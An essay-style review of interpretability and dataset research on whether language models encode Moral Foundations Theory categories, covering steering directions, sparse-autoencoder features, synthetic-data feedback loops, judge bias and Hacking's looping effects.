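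Suppose a layer had only two activations. Two loyalty scenes have activations (5, 5) and (7, 5), which average (6, 5). Two breaches of convention have (2, 1) and (4, 1), which average (3, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives the loyalty direction, (0.6, 0.8). A new text's score is 0.6 times its first activation plus 0.8 times its second. A Reddit post at (5, 4) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, while a post at (4, 2) scores 4.0, so the first post lies further along the loyalty direction.

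To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it runs. Adding twice the direction to (5, 4) gives (6.2, 5.6), which raises the score to 8.2.

Any two groups of sentences with different average activations will give a direction, even if someone formed the groups by tossing a coin. A direction is therefore interesting only if it also separates the groups in texts not used to compute it.

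The choice of scenes matters too. For the scenes about emotional harm, Yu and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to write about strangers and to avoid family, close friends and anyone with authority over anyone else. They also asked for twelve scenes in each of ten everyday contexts, so that the direction wouldn't simply track a setting. After experts had reviewed the new scenes, 39 people, mostly doctoral students, rated how wrong the behaviour was in both the original vignettes and the new scenes. The averages were 3.45 and 3.31 out of 5, which were equivalent by Yu and colleagues' statistical test. But the survey didn't include a question about why the behaviour was wrong, a check that the original vignettes had passed and that was never run on the new scenes.

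### Do the directions work on new texts?

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundations, keeping only posts with a single, high-confidence label. For each foundation, they measured the difference between the average scores of its posts and of non-moral posts, relative to the spread of scores within each group. If loyalty posts average 5.4, non-moral posts average 5.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations.

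Yu and colleagues tested seven base models on five foundations, and the posts separated in all 35 combinations, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Base models haven't gone through post-training, so they conclude that the structure comes from learning to predict ordinary text. Post-training then altered the structure differently across models, for instance strengthening care in Llama 3.1 8B and weakening all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B.

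Most of these distances are small. In the base model with the strongest results, a randomly chosen foundation post outscored a randomly chosen comparison post 66% of the time, averaged over the five foundations, compared with 50% for guessing. For loyalty, the median across the base models was only 56%.

The perfect count is also partly due to how the researchers chose layers. At some layers a direction worked backwards, scoring the foundation's posts lower than the non-moral ones. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B this happened at 33% of layers, on average. Yu and colleagues report these reversals, but they left the reversed layers out of the main measure and then took the layer with the largest distance. The result could hardly have been negative, and in that model it was the largest of about 20 distances. Those distances weren't independent, because neighbouring layers tend to give similar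 results, but it would still have been fairer to choose the layer with half of the posts and measure the distance with the other half.

A bigger problem is that the tests compare each foundation with non-moral posts. A single direction for moral talk in general would separate both loyalty posts and care posts from non-moral posts, so all 35 tests could succeed in a model that didn't distinguish loyalty from care. To find out whether a model has several foundations, researchers have to compare the foundations with one another, and the results of those comparisons fit MFT much less well.

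### Comparing the foundations with one another

If models followed MFT's grouping, posts about care and fairness should lie close together, as should posts about loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues measured the distance between every pair in all 14 models, including the post-trained ones.

| Foundations | What MFT's grouping suggests | What Yu and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | Close, but distinct | They nearly coincide in all 14 models |
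| Fairness | Nearer to care than to authority | Nearer to authority than to care in 12 models |
| Sanctity | Near loyalty and authority | Apart from the other four in 12 models |

The distance between loyalty and authority ranged from 0.06 to 0.27. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.07, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart. The researchers again used the best layer for each pair, which favors finding separation. The models' geometry looks more like three groups than five, with care and sanctity each on their own and fairness, loyalty and authority together.

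The closeness of loyalty and authority deserves more weight than the 35 successes. The vignettes and the Reddit labels both treat the two as separate, so if the results only reflected that assumption, loyalty and authority should have stayed apart. Their closeness also matches evidence from people, since loyalty and authority items formed a single cluster in one analysis during the MFQ-2's development.

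Another possible explanation is that the models distinguish loyalty from authority in some way that the direction misses. The loyalty scenes use more cheerful words than the authority scenes, probably because so many of them involve someone celebrating or praising the wrong side. A direction computed from those scenes may partly track cheerfulness, which would be little help in sorting Reddit posts.

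Reblitz-Richardson found a different arrangement in smaller base models, using pairs of moral and neutral sentences. Care and sanctity grouped together most consistently, appearing in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers in one model. Like Yu and colleagues, Reblitz-Richardson didn't find MFT's two groups, but the statistical test could hardly have confirmed them. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. The two studies' disagreement about sanctity is more informative, because it suggests that the geometry depends a good deal on which models and sentences researchers use.

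In their conclusion, Yu and colleagues write that models separate moral content into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions", and that this provides "computational support for pluralist frameworks". They are more cautious in an appendix, where they say that the arrangement of the foundations isn't "a direct test of MFT" as an account of how people think about morality, and suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority lie close together because training rewards compliance.

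The appendix's caution is right, but it applies equally to the conclusion. If training can push fairness towards authority, it can also push care away from sanctity. Post-training also can't fully explain fairness's position, because fairness was nearer to authority in six of the seven base models too. And "irreducible" doesn't suit a set of five dimensions when two of them nearly coincide.

Pluralism doesn't depend on MFT's exact list, so finding three groups is still consistent with it. But the finding is also consistent with the rival account, on which people judge acts by the harm they see in them, because that account doesn't predict a single direction. A scene about mocking a stranger and a scene about urinating in a pool differ in almost every word, and a model has to tell them apart to understand them at all. It could do so whether people condemn the two acts for one reason or for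 two.

### What happens when researchers push the model?

A direction might be readable in a model's activations without affecting its answers. To check, Yu and colleagues added each direction to the activations, in amounts from −20% to +20% of their usual size, and gave the models the MFQ-2 at each setting. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in a straight line with the amount added. The changes barely reduced the models' general abilities. In the 11 models tested for this, scores on a standard test of academic knowledge never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points.

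This is decent evidence that the directions influence the answers. But the researchers again tried every layer and chose among those where the response was already positive and close to linear. The 68 successes mean that nearly every combination had at least one such layer out of several dozen. The count also covers only each direction's effect on its own foundation, so a direction that made a model agree more strongly with moral statements of every kind would have passed.

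Yu and colleagues then tried Schwartz's values questionnaire, which comes from a different theory. This time they used a single direction from the authority scenes to the care scenes. They predicted that a push towards care would raise scores for universalism and benevolence, lower scores for tradition and conformity, and move two broader scores that include these values. The predictions had the right sign in 64 of 84 cases (76%). They were all correct in some models and all wrong in the base version of Mistral 7B. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

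The 84 cases overlap because the broader scores are averages that include the narrower ones. The result still shows that the direction isn't tied to the MFQ-2's wording. The contrast that carried over was between kindness and obedience, which almost any theory of values would include. The experiment didn't test loyalty, fairness or sanctity. Schwartz's questionnaire also wasn't entirely new to the models if they resemble those Han and colleagues studied, which showed strong signs of having memorised a longer version.

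Yu and colleagues also broke the directions into smaller parts using sparse autoencoders, programs that represent a model's activations as a few active "features" out of tens of thousands. For each foundation, they took the ten features closest to its direction. Pushing the model along these features together usually changed its MFQ-2 scores more than pushing it along the whole direction did. They then had GPT-5.1 describe what the texts that most activated each feature had in common and match the feature to a foundation or to none. Five experts in MFT checked the results.

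Some of the labels fit, such as "care" for a feature that responds to descriptions of extreme suffering. Others stretch the categories far. A feature for low-calorie, nutritious food counts as care, one for the quality of scientific studies counts as fairness, and one for job titles such as "assistant professor" counts as authority. GPT-5.1 could answer "none", but it had just been given the definitions of the five foundations, and the features came from a search for those foundations. No feature received a confident loyalty label, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the limited sample of texts.

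Even a successful push doesn't show that a model uses that particular direction to represent loyalty. Suppose that in the two-number example, the rest of the model used only the sum of the two numbers. Adding (0.6, 0.8) would then have exactly the same effect as adding (1.4, 0), although they point in different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalizes this argument. Some changes to the activations make no difference to later layers, so many different vectors can produce nearly the same output.

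They tested this in two models with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to its effect. Two methods of computing a direction also gave similar effects, even when the resulting vectors pointed in very different directions. The experiment is less convincing than the algebra, because two vectors will also look equivalent if neither has much effect. But the algebra is enough to show that steering alone can't identify one direction as the model's concept of loyalty.

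### Would another way of sorting the scenes work too?

Sorting the same vignettes by setting and subtracting averages would give a direction for each setting, but nobody would conclude from this that people have an innate system for school. The coach who celebrates with the winning opponents would go under sport, the girl who laughs at a student in the school play under school, and scenes between relatives under home. The school direction would very likely give high scores to new Reddit posts about teachers and exams, and adding it to a model's activations might well make the model rate school as more important on a questionnaire.

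School is real, and a direction for school scenes would show that the model had learned something about it. Similarly, a loyalty direction that works on new texts shows that the model can distinguish loyalty scenes from other scenes. It doesn't show that this distinction is basic, in the sense that moral judgment is built from it. The same vignettes could support directions for home, school and sport as well as for care, loyalty and authority, and finding one set wouldn't be evidence against the other.

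Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar experiment with different sentences, computing directions for the six foundations, including liberty. The experiment also covered six non-moral distinctions: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Each non-moral direction reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, and the foundations did about as well. These figures aren't precise, because the test sets had only 16 sentences for each foundation, but they don't distinguish a moral foundation such as loyalty from a grammatical feature such as tense.

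The study did find one difference, which is that the moral directions were more alike than the non-moral ones. Their average similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral directions, on a scale where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. The moral directions evidently share something, which might be moral content in general or just emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this open. Either way, the moral directions stand out for what they share, which does not support dividing them into six.

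Personality research offers a more striking comparison. Jung's followers describe eight "cognitive functions", such as extraverted feeling, or attention to a group's mood and harmony. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, including Aladdin and Jay Gatsby. Three models then played the characters and answered a Jungian questionnaire. For each function, the researchers subtracted the average activations of the ten lowest-scoring characters from those of the ten highest.

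Steering with these directions changed the scores for all eight functions in all three models, by as much as 52.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a two-dimensional plot, the directions formed a pattern resembling Jung's distinction between judging and perceiving. If a match between a theory's groups and a model's geometry were good evidence for the theory, Jung's theory would be better supported here than MFT.

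Zai and colleagues write that their results "should not be read as evidence for Jungian theory", which has much less support among psychologists than the Big Five personality traits. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports directions for the Big Five that predict characters' trait scores and shift a model's questionnaire answers, although other text in the prompt can easily override the steering. So the approach works for one of psychology's best-supported schemes and for one of its more doubtful ones. We can't tell from its success with MFT whether MFT is more like the Big Five or Jungian theory.

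Jungian directions may still pick up real differences between characters. Some characters care about harmony more than others, and a questionnaire can detect this even if Jung's eight functions describe personality poorly. The foundation directions could likewise reflect real differences between moral scenes, even if MFT's list is only one of several useful ways to divide them.

### A taxonomy that researchers invented

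School, tense and personality all existed before anyone looked for them in a model. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on a taxonomy they had made up. It contained eight imaginary entities with names like "bisder" and "ruper", whose properties were nonsense phrases such as "gruffles deakly". The entities formed four pairs, and the pairs formed two groups of two pairs each. Two members of a pair shared six properties, members of different pairs in the same group shared four, and all eight entities shared two.

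The researchers wrote sentences that each gave one entity one property, without ever naming a category. They mixed these into the models' ordinary training text, at about 2–4% of the total, for 5,000 steps. Then they grouped the entities by how similar their activations were. The grouping matched the invented taxonomy perfectly in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and almost perfectly in a smaller model.

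The models also used the categories. When a model learned a new property of one entity, it assigned that property a higher probability for the entity's partner than it assigned to other entities' properties. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text.

The grouping method always produces a tree of nested pairs, so the tree's shape is not a discovery. But the method could easily have grouped the wrong entities together, and it did so before the extra training. The models had learned the scheme from the text.

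This shows that researchers can recover a taxonomy from a model even when the taxonomy describes nothing outside the training text. The invented scheme described that text accurately, since the entities in it shared properties in the pattern the tree laid out. Similarly, finding the foundations in a model could show that moral writing on the web follows those categories to some extent, but it can't show why.

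The foundations also did worse than the invented scheme on a roughly similar test. Reblitz-Richardson grouped moral sentences by their activations in a larger OLMo 2 model, without using the foundation labels. The groups barely matched the foundations, scoring 0.032 at best on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. In this model, researchers could use labels to find a direction for each foundation, but the foundations weren't the main way the sentences differed.

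The comparison is somewhat unfair to MFT. Sobotka and colleagues had eight entities with perfectly regular properties and a method suited to the shape of their tree. Moral sentences differ in moral content but also in topic, length and style, any of which could dominate the groups. The low score makes it hard to maintain that the foundations stand out by themselves, though the model may still contain them.

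### Where could a base model have learned the foundations?

The best reply to the worry about circularity is that base models had no training specific to the foundations, such as labelled vignettes or rewards for separating loyalty from care. If the distinctions appear anyway, they must come from the way people write.

But "the way people write" includes writing about MFT. A base model could have learned some of the scheme from that, just as other models learned what "bisder" and "ruper" have in common.

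*Latent Taxonomies* shows that this could happen, but not that it did. Sobotka and colleagues put their invented facts into every batch of training text, whereas writing about MFT must make up a far smaller share of text on the web. The effect was weaker but still present when the invented sentences made up only about 0.1% of the text. It also faded within a few hundred steps after training on those sentences stopped. If knowledge of MFT is equally fragile, occasional articles about it may not have shaped the models much.

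Ordinary vocabulary is probably the larger influence. Reblitz-Richardson tracked a small model early in its training and found that accuracy at telling moral sentences from matched neutral ones rose from 51%, about chance, to 87% after 2,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. That seems very early for a model to have picked up an academic theory. However, the test covered only whether a sentence was moral, and telling one foundation from another may take longer.

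If the directions came from ordinary vocabulary, that would support MFT somewhat, because people might write differently about loyalty and authority because they are separate foundations, as in MFT. But people also write differently about teammates and bosses because teams and offices are different settings, with their own words for what goes wrong. A model could learn to separate the two kinds of scene from those words alone.

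## Do repeated rounds of training and testing strengthen the categories?

Repeated rounds could strengthen the categories, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this for moral categories. To test it, researchers could have a model write data labelled by moral foundation, train a new model on that data, have the new model write the next batch, and check after several rounds whether the foundations had become easier to tell apart. Researchers have run similar loops with biographies, handwritten digits and news summaries. Their results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how people filter the data and how much fresh human material they add.

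### Chains and feedback loops

Most of the studies described so far are chains, which use one list of categories at every stage but feed nothing from the last stage back into the first. Condez and colleagues, for example, used the same five categories to label pictures, train MoralCLIP on them and test it. If they had then used MoralCLIP to label images for a new classifier, the process would have been a feedback loop, in which each round's output changes the next round's input.

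Chains and loops can mislead people in different ways. In a chain, results may agree with one another simply because researchers keep using the same list. In a loop, the data change too. Later models may see fewer and fewer texts that don't fit the list, so even a careful analysis of those texts would find cleaner categories than people's own writing contains. (Hacking's "looping" is a narrower idea, since it requires a classification to change the people it describes.)

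### How a model's output could return

Repeated rounds can strengthen the categories most directly when one group releases a synthetic dataset and another trains on it. The closest example of a full cycle involving moral categories is *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai, 2026), which merged three existing collections into a dataset of 421,662 samples. Some scenarios had no foundation labels, so Zeng and Mai trained a small model to rate them from 0 to 4 on each of the five foundations. In tests, the model gave the exact rating 54% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time.

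The model was trained on scenarios labeled only with the foundations annotators had linked to them, but it was then used to rate every foundation for every new scenario. Its training included no examples of how to rate sanctity when a scenario was unrelated to it. The ratings are now in a public dataset meant for fine-tuning. Zeng and Mai fine-tuned a language model on this dataset and tested whether the model's choices matched its stated values. They didn't test how it scored on the foundations or have it write or label new data.

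Models can also label new human text. Skorski and Landowska prompted models to answer only true or false for each of the five foundations, so the models, like many human annotators, couldn't report a concern outside the list. The labels can be poor, too. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* reports that GPT-4 was 90% to 98% accurate for each foundation on Reddit comments, mainly because most comments lacked most foundations. Its F1 for care was only .53. If researchers train the next classifier on labels like these, it learns the errors too, even though people wrote every comment.

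Psychological research could strengthen the categories in a third way. Researchers already have models play survey participants, and *Political Bias in LLMs* (2024) had populations of 50 simulated people answer the MFQ. A feedback loop would form if psychologists used such answers to choose questionnaire items or revise the theory, and those changes then shaped the next datasets.

The loop could also run through citations, without any retraining. Yu and colleagues offer their results as support for pluralist theories of morality. If psychologists cite those results, and computer scientists then cite the psychologists when choosing a taxonomy, each field will seem to confirm the other. Some uncertainty already gets lost as claims move between the fields. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* describes the five-factor model as "consistently emerging across diverse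 cultures", though that model has usually missed the standard for a good fit.

Finally, talking to models may shift people's own moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked with a model built on duty-based principles ended up about 0.8 standard deviations more inclined to judge by duties than a control group. Their later writing could end up in training data, though the principles in this study weren't MFT's.

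The released labels, the simulated participants and the claims of support all exist, but there is no documented case in which any of them fed back into later training and testing and made the foundations look more distinct.

### An illustration with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how a loop could strengthen the categories. Suppose half of human moral texts mix two foundations, like the comment about the friend who lied to her boss to protect her brother. A filter keeps 90% of the texts that express one foundation and 40% of the mixed ones. The next model produces both kinds of text in the same proportions as the filtered set, and its output goes through the same filter.

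If m is the share of mixed texts in one round, the share in the next round is

m′ = 0.4m / (0.4m + 0.9(1 − m))

Of 100 texts, the filter keeps 20 of the 50 mixed texts and 45 of the 50 others, so the mixed share falls from 50% to 20 ÷ 65, or about 31%. Two more rounds reduce it to 16% and then 8%.

Now suppose that half of each new corpus is unfiltered human text, in which the mixed share is always 50%. The rule becomes

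m′ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4m / (0.4m + 0.9(1 − m))

and the mixed share settles near 34%. The table also shows what happens if the human text makes up only a tenth of the corpus, or if it makes up half but goes through the same filter.

| What each new corpus contains | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only filtered model text | 50% | 31% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
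| One-tenth unfiltered human text | 50% | 33% | 21% | 14% | 9% |
| Half unfiltered human text | 50% | 40% | 37% | 35% | 34% |
| Half human text, filtered in the same way | 50% | 31% | 24% | 21% | 21% |

The last row matters because researchers often filter human texts for clear cases, and adding human data helps much less when the awkward examples have been removed. When the corpus contains only filtered model text, the biggest drop comes in the first round, so a single filtering step can cause much of the drop without repeated rounds.

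Nobody knows the real figures, and the real process is messier than this example. A language model trained on a few thousand tidy loyalty stories has also learned from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, so the stories wouldn't erase what it learned about conflicts between loyalty and honesty. The example fits best where someone trains a small model mainly on moral data, or where the same kind of filtered text makes up much of later models' training data about morality.

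*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version of this model in theoretical work. In each round, users choose the outputs they like best, a new model trains on those outputs, and the users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. Without outside data, one kind of output can take over completely if it has a large enough initial advantage. Adding enough outside data makes the system reach the same end point wherever it starts.

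This suggests that, without a fixed number of examples per foundation, repeated rounds might leave only care, which models already tend to favour. People who build moral datasets usually fix that number, which would stop care from taking over but would not protect texts that mix foundations. Repeated rounds with balanced data could therefore keep all five categories while making them look more separate than they are.

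### Training on a model's own output

Experiments show that repeated rounds of training can change what models produce, though not always in the same direction. In the best-known early result, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade when they repeatedly train on unfiltered output from earlier models. Researchers call this degradation model collapse, and rare kinds of output disappear first.

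Fresh human data can prevent collapse, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of it are not enough, and argues that the amount needed is greater than earlier work implied. Keeping old data also helps. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models can avoid collapse when synthetic data is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

Those results mostly concern unfiltered output, whereas moral datasets usually go through some kind of check. The most relevant work on filtering, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), studies a loop in which a model generates data, a checker accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. The paper proves that, in a simple statistical setting (linear regression), the model converges to the answer the checker uses as its standard.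 A stricter checker makes the model converge faster but doesn't change the answer it reaches.

Yi and colleagues then tried the loop with handwritten digits. A model trained on only 500 real images generated new ones, then retrained on the 10% of its images of each digit that a checker rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, its images scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, close to the 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Weaker checkers gave smaller gains, and some eventually made the images worse. They also suspect that their checker limited the variety of the images by rejecting too many of the digits that were hard to generate.

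This is encouraging for loops with a reliable checker. Handwritten digits can be compared with real ones, and in their news experiment, Yi and colleagues kept the model's summaries that best matched human-written ones. A checker of moral texts usually has only the theory's definitions, which it uses to judge whether a story clearly expresses loyalty, for example. If the result for linear regression carries over, repeated rounds would bring the model closer to the checker's idea of loyalty, whether or not people think about loyalty that way. What happened to the difficult digits might also happen to mixed cases.

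The closest experiment with social categories concerns gender and occupation. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five more rounds on biographies it had written itself. They measured how differently it recognised the professions of men and women. This gap rose from 10.3 to 13.2 during training on the human biographies. When the model wrote each new biography by continuing the opening of a human one, the gap rose to 19.4 after five rounds. Existing stereotypes about nurses and professors also grew stronger.

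Proskurina and colleagues call the pattern consistent, but in one of their runs, where the model wrote complete biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model had become worse at recognising professions in general, so the smaller gap wasn't a real improvement. Two other runs used each round's model only to write the data and restarted training from an earlier model. In those runs, the gap ended at 17.9 and 18.9.

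Repeated rounds of training and testing on moral categories might strengthen associations in a similar way, tying loyalty more closely to teams and flags, and sanctity to churches and dirt. The categories would then be easier for a classifier to separate. But the biography experiment tracked associations between gender and profession, both already recorded in the data. It didn't test whether repeated training can make a doubtful set of categories look natural.

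Some evidence also suggests that the values of successive commercial models are becoming more alike. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values models express cluster more tightly in later releases, most clearly from GPT-2 to GPT-5. A loop of training and testing might cause this, but so might differences in size, training text and post-training, and the study can't separate these causes. It also mapped values onto Schwartz's scheme rather than MFT's.

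*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that mixing in real data only partly restores variety, and suggests alternating between conflicting filtering criteria from round to round. For moral data, researchers could filter one round by MFT and the next by Morality as Cooperation. The comment about the friend is a poor example of any single foundation, but it could be a clear example of helping family.

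### Models that judge related models

In many of these pipelines the checker is itself a language model, which can favour text from certain models. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models can recognise their own writing and tend to rate it higher than other writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that checkers also favour other models trained on the checker's writing.

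The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. For each pair of judges, the researchers measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The table shows the average excess for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, with Mistral 7B as the student.

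| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The judges were poor at recognising their students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely. Style seems to matter more. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the excess for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9%. The bias was stronger on subjective questions than on ones with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Moral dilemmas are among the most subjective questions, which is a reason to worry about MFD-LLM, where GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas, graded them and was then tested on them.

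Using a judge from another company can remove a bias towards one company's style, but not a preference that both companies' models share. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, they found almost no excess, with scores between −0.1% and 1.7%. This could mean that neither model was biased or that both shared the same preferences, because the measure only detects disagreement between judges. This limitation is particularly important for moral categories because models from every company can probably recognise a textbook example of loyalty. If they all prefer such examples to mixed ones, changing the judge will leave the bias towards MFT in place.

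### Simulated participants and moral stereotypes

Psychologists became more interested in simulated participants partly because models' moral judgments resembled people's. In one early study, GPT-3.5's ratings of moral scenarios correlated at .95 with human ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes the conclusion that models can therefore replace people. But researchers have already used simulated samples extensively in psychology, economics, sociology and marketing, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

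A correlation of .95 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can do well by rating murder worse than rudeness, as most people do. Factor analysis depends on how people differ from one another, and average ratings for each scenario can match almost perfectly without reflecting those differences.

Models often get the averages wrong too, at least outside the West. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, PNAS, March 2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers asked several versions of GPT how the average person in each country would answer questions about the six categories of the MFQ-2, and repeated each question ten times, for 103,680 answers in total.

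The models tended to overestimate moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They made the largest errors for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. They also underestimated equality and purity in most countries. The pattern appeared again when the researchers surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages, so language doesn't seem to explain it. The main survey was online, so the participants may have been better educated and more connected than their compatriots. But if that made them more like Westerners, it should have reduced the models' errors.

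Zewail and colleagues also repeated the comparison with Morality as Cooperation, using data from 63 countries, and found the same pattern. This means the errors don't depend on MFT's categories, but it also means the study provides little evidence about whether those categories are right. The study compared how high the scores were and didn't test whether the answers grouped as the theory predicts.

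In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. Two of her co-authors helped develop MFT and its questionnaires, so this warning comes from people who might have gained from cheap simulated respondents.

Stereotypes could also make the foundations look tidier. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports that people exaggerate the moral differences between the two groups. If models exaggerate them too, nearly every simulated conservative would score high on all three binding foundations, whereas real samples include conservatives who care little about purity and liberals who strongly value loyalty.

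Some designs go further and build the foundations into the participants. In one version of the prompt in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026), a simulated manager receives a score from 0 to 10 on each moral foundation and then fills in the MFQ. This can show whether a model follows its instructions. But if researchers gave a thousand such managers random scores and ran a factor analysis on their answers, they would find five clean factors, because a manager with 9 for loyalty and 2 for authority would presumably endorse the loyalty items and reject the authority ones. They would find five factors just as easily if the prompt had assigned scores for five made-up categories.

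## Is this a looping effect in Hacking's sense?

For the most part it isn't. In the looping effects that the philosopher Ian Hacking described, people change because of how experts classify them, and the experts then have to revise the classification. In the cycle of moral datasets, models and tests, the list of foundations mostly stays the same while researchers choose texts and train models to fit it. Parts of the cycle come close to looping, though, and the best candidate for a true looping effect is people learning to describe themselves by their foundation scores.

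### Hacking's account

Hacking set out the effect in *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995). Khalidi's *Interactive Kinds* (2010) quotes that paper's description of human kinds as those that "primarily sort people, their actions, and behavior". Judging is something people do, so a scheme for sorting moral judgments falls within the theory's scope.

In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) contrasted interactive kinds with indifferent ones. The "child viewer" of television is an interactive kind. Children already watched television, but once researchers began writing about the child viewer, some parents started to treat their own children as child viewers. Children also heard the theories, and adapted to them or rejected them. Researchers may then have to revise their findings because the children have changed. Quarks are an indifferent kind, since calling something a quark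 makes no difference to it. People can affect indifferent kinds in other ways, such as by manufacturing plutonium, but plutonium doesn't behave differently because it has a name.

Hacking (2007), in *Kinds of People*, uses multiple personality as an easy example. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, and a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen. The larger numbers became part of the standard description, and therapists encouraged patients to produce more. Psychiatrists also taught that the cause was forgotten sexual abuse in early childhood, and patients then reported memories of it. In 1983 Hacking predicted that people with multiple personalities would never have "split bars" as gay people had gay bars, but he went to one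 in 1991.

The name of the diagnosis couldn't have had all these effects by itself. Hacking lists five things that interact, and each has a rough counterpart in MFT.

| Element | Multiple personality | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The diagnosis | The list of foundations |
| People | Patients who received the diagnosis | People who take the questionnaires, perhaps |
| Institutions | Clinics, a professional society, television talk shows | Universities, research groups, AI companies |
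| Knowledge | The belief that childhood abuse causes the condition | The finding that conservatives give more weight to loyalty |
| Experts | Psychiatrists and therapists | Psychologists, and the computer scientists who borrow their scheme |

Hacking uses "knowledge" to mean whatever people accept as knowledge at the time. He points out that beliefs we later regard as terrible mistakes affect people just as much as true ones do. A looping effect could therefore occur whether or not MFT is right.

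Hacking also noticed that supporters of the diagnosis searched for multiple personalities in earlier times, because finding them there made a contested category seem more genuine. Reports that language models contain the foundations can appeal for the same reason. But the models' training data may include text about MFT, so they provide much less independent evidence than the distant past.

### What is being classified?

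The row for people is the difficult one in the table. Patients received the diagnosis of multiple personality, but the labels in most of the moral datasets apply to tweets, pictures and invented scenes.

A label doesn't change the tweet it is applied to. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, distinguishes a change in a thing from a change in how people see it. A woman who loses weight because of fashionable ideas about beauty changes shape. Someone looking at a photograph of the first Miss World may find her plump by today's standards, but the photograph hasn't changed. Labels affect texts only in the second way. When annotators label the comment about the friend who lied to her boss as "loyalty", people may read it differently afterwards, but the words are the same. Filtering changes which comments are in the collection, not the comments themselves.

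Training in MFT teaches annotators to see "family" as a sign of loyalty and lying as a kind of cheating. But nobody is classifying the annotators. In Hacking's scheme they are closer to junior experts, like therapists at a weekend training course. The training might also affect their own morals, so that a student who has spent months looking for sanctity in tweets comes to care about it more. Hoover and colleagues measured their annotators' foundation scores only after the labelling, so their data can't show whether this happened.

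The best candidates are people who learn their own scores. Suppose Anna reads Haidt's *The Righteous Mind*, takes the MFQ and finds that she scores high on loyalty. She begins to think of herself as having a strong loyalty foundation. A year later she is harder on the coach who celebrated with the winning opponents and the mayor who praised the neighbouring town, because she now sees both as disloyal.

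Anna's case alone would not be a looping effect. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, restates an argument from 2007 that Hacking conflates classificatory feedback, in which a label changes the people who receive it, with looping, in which those changes force experts to revise the label's meaning. A diagnosis of depression will change how a patient feels and behaves, but psychiatrists would have to redefine depression only if a large number of patients changed in the same way. In Anna's case, psychologists might have to revise the loyalty scale if thousands of high scorers began to treat criticism of their political party as betrayal, so that answers to questions about parties started to correlate with answers to questions about country and team.

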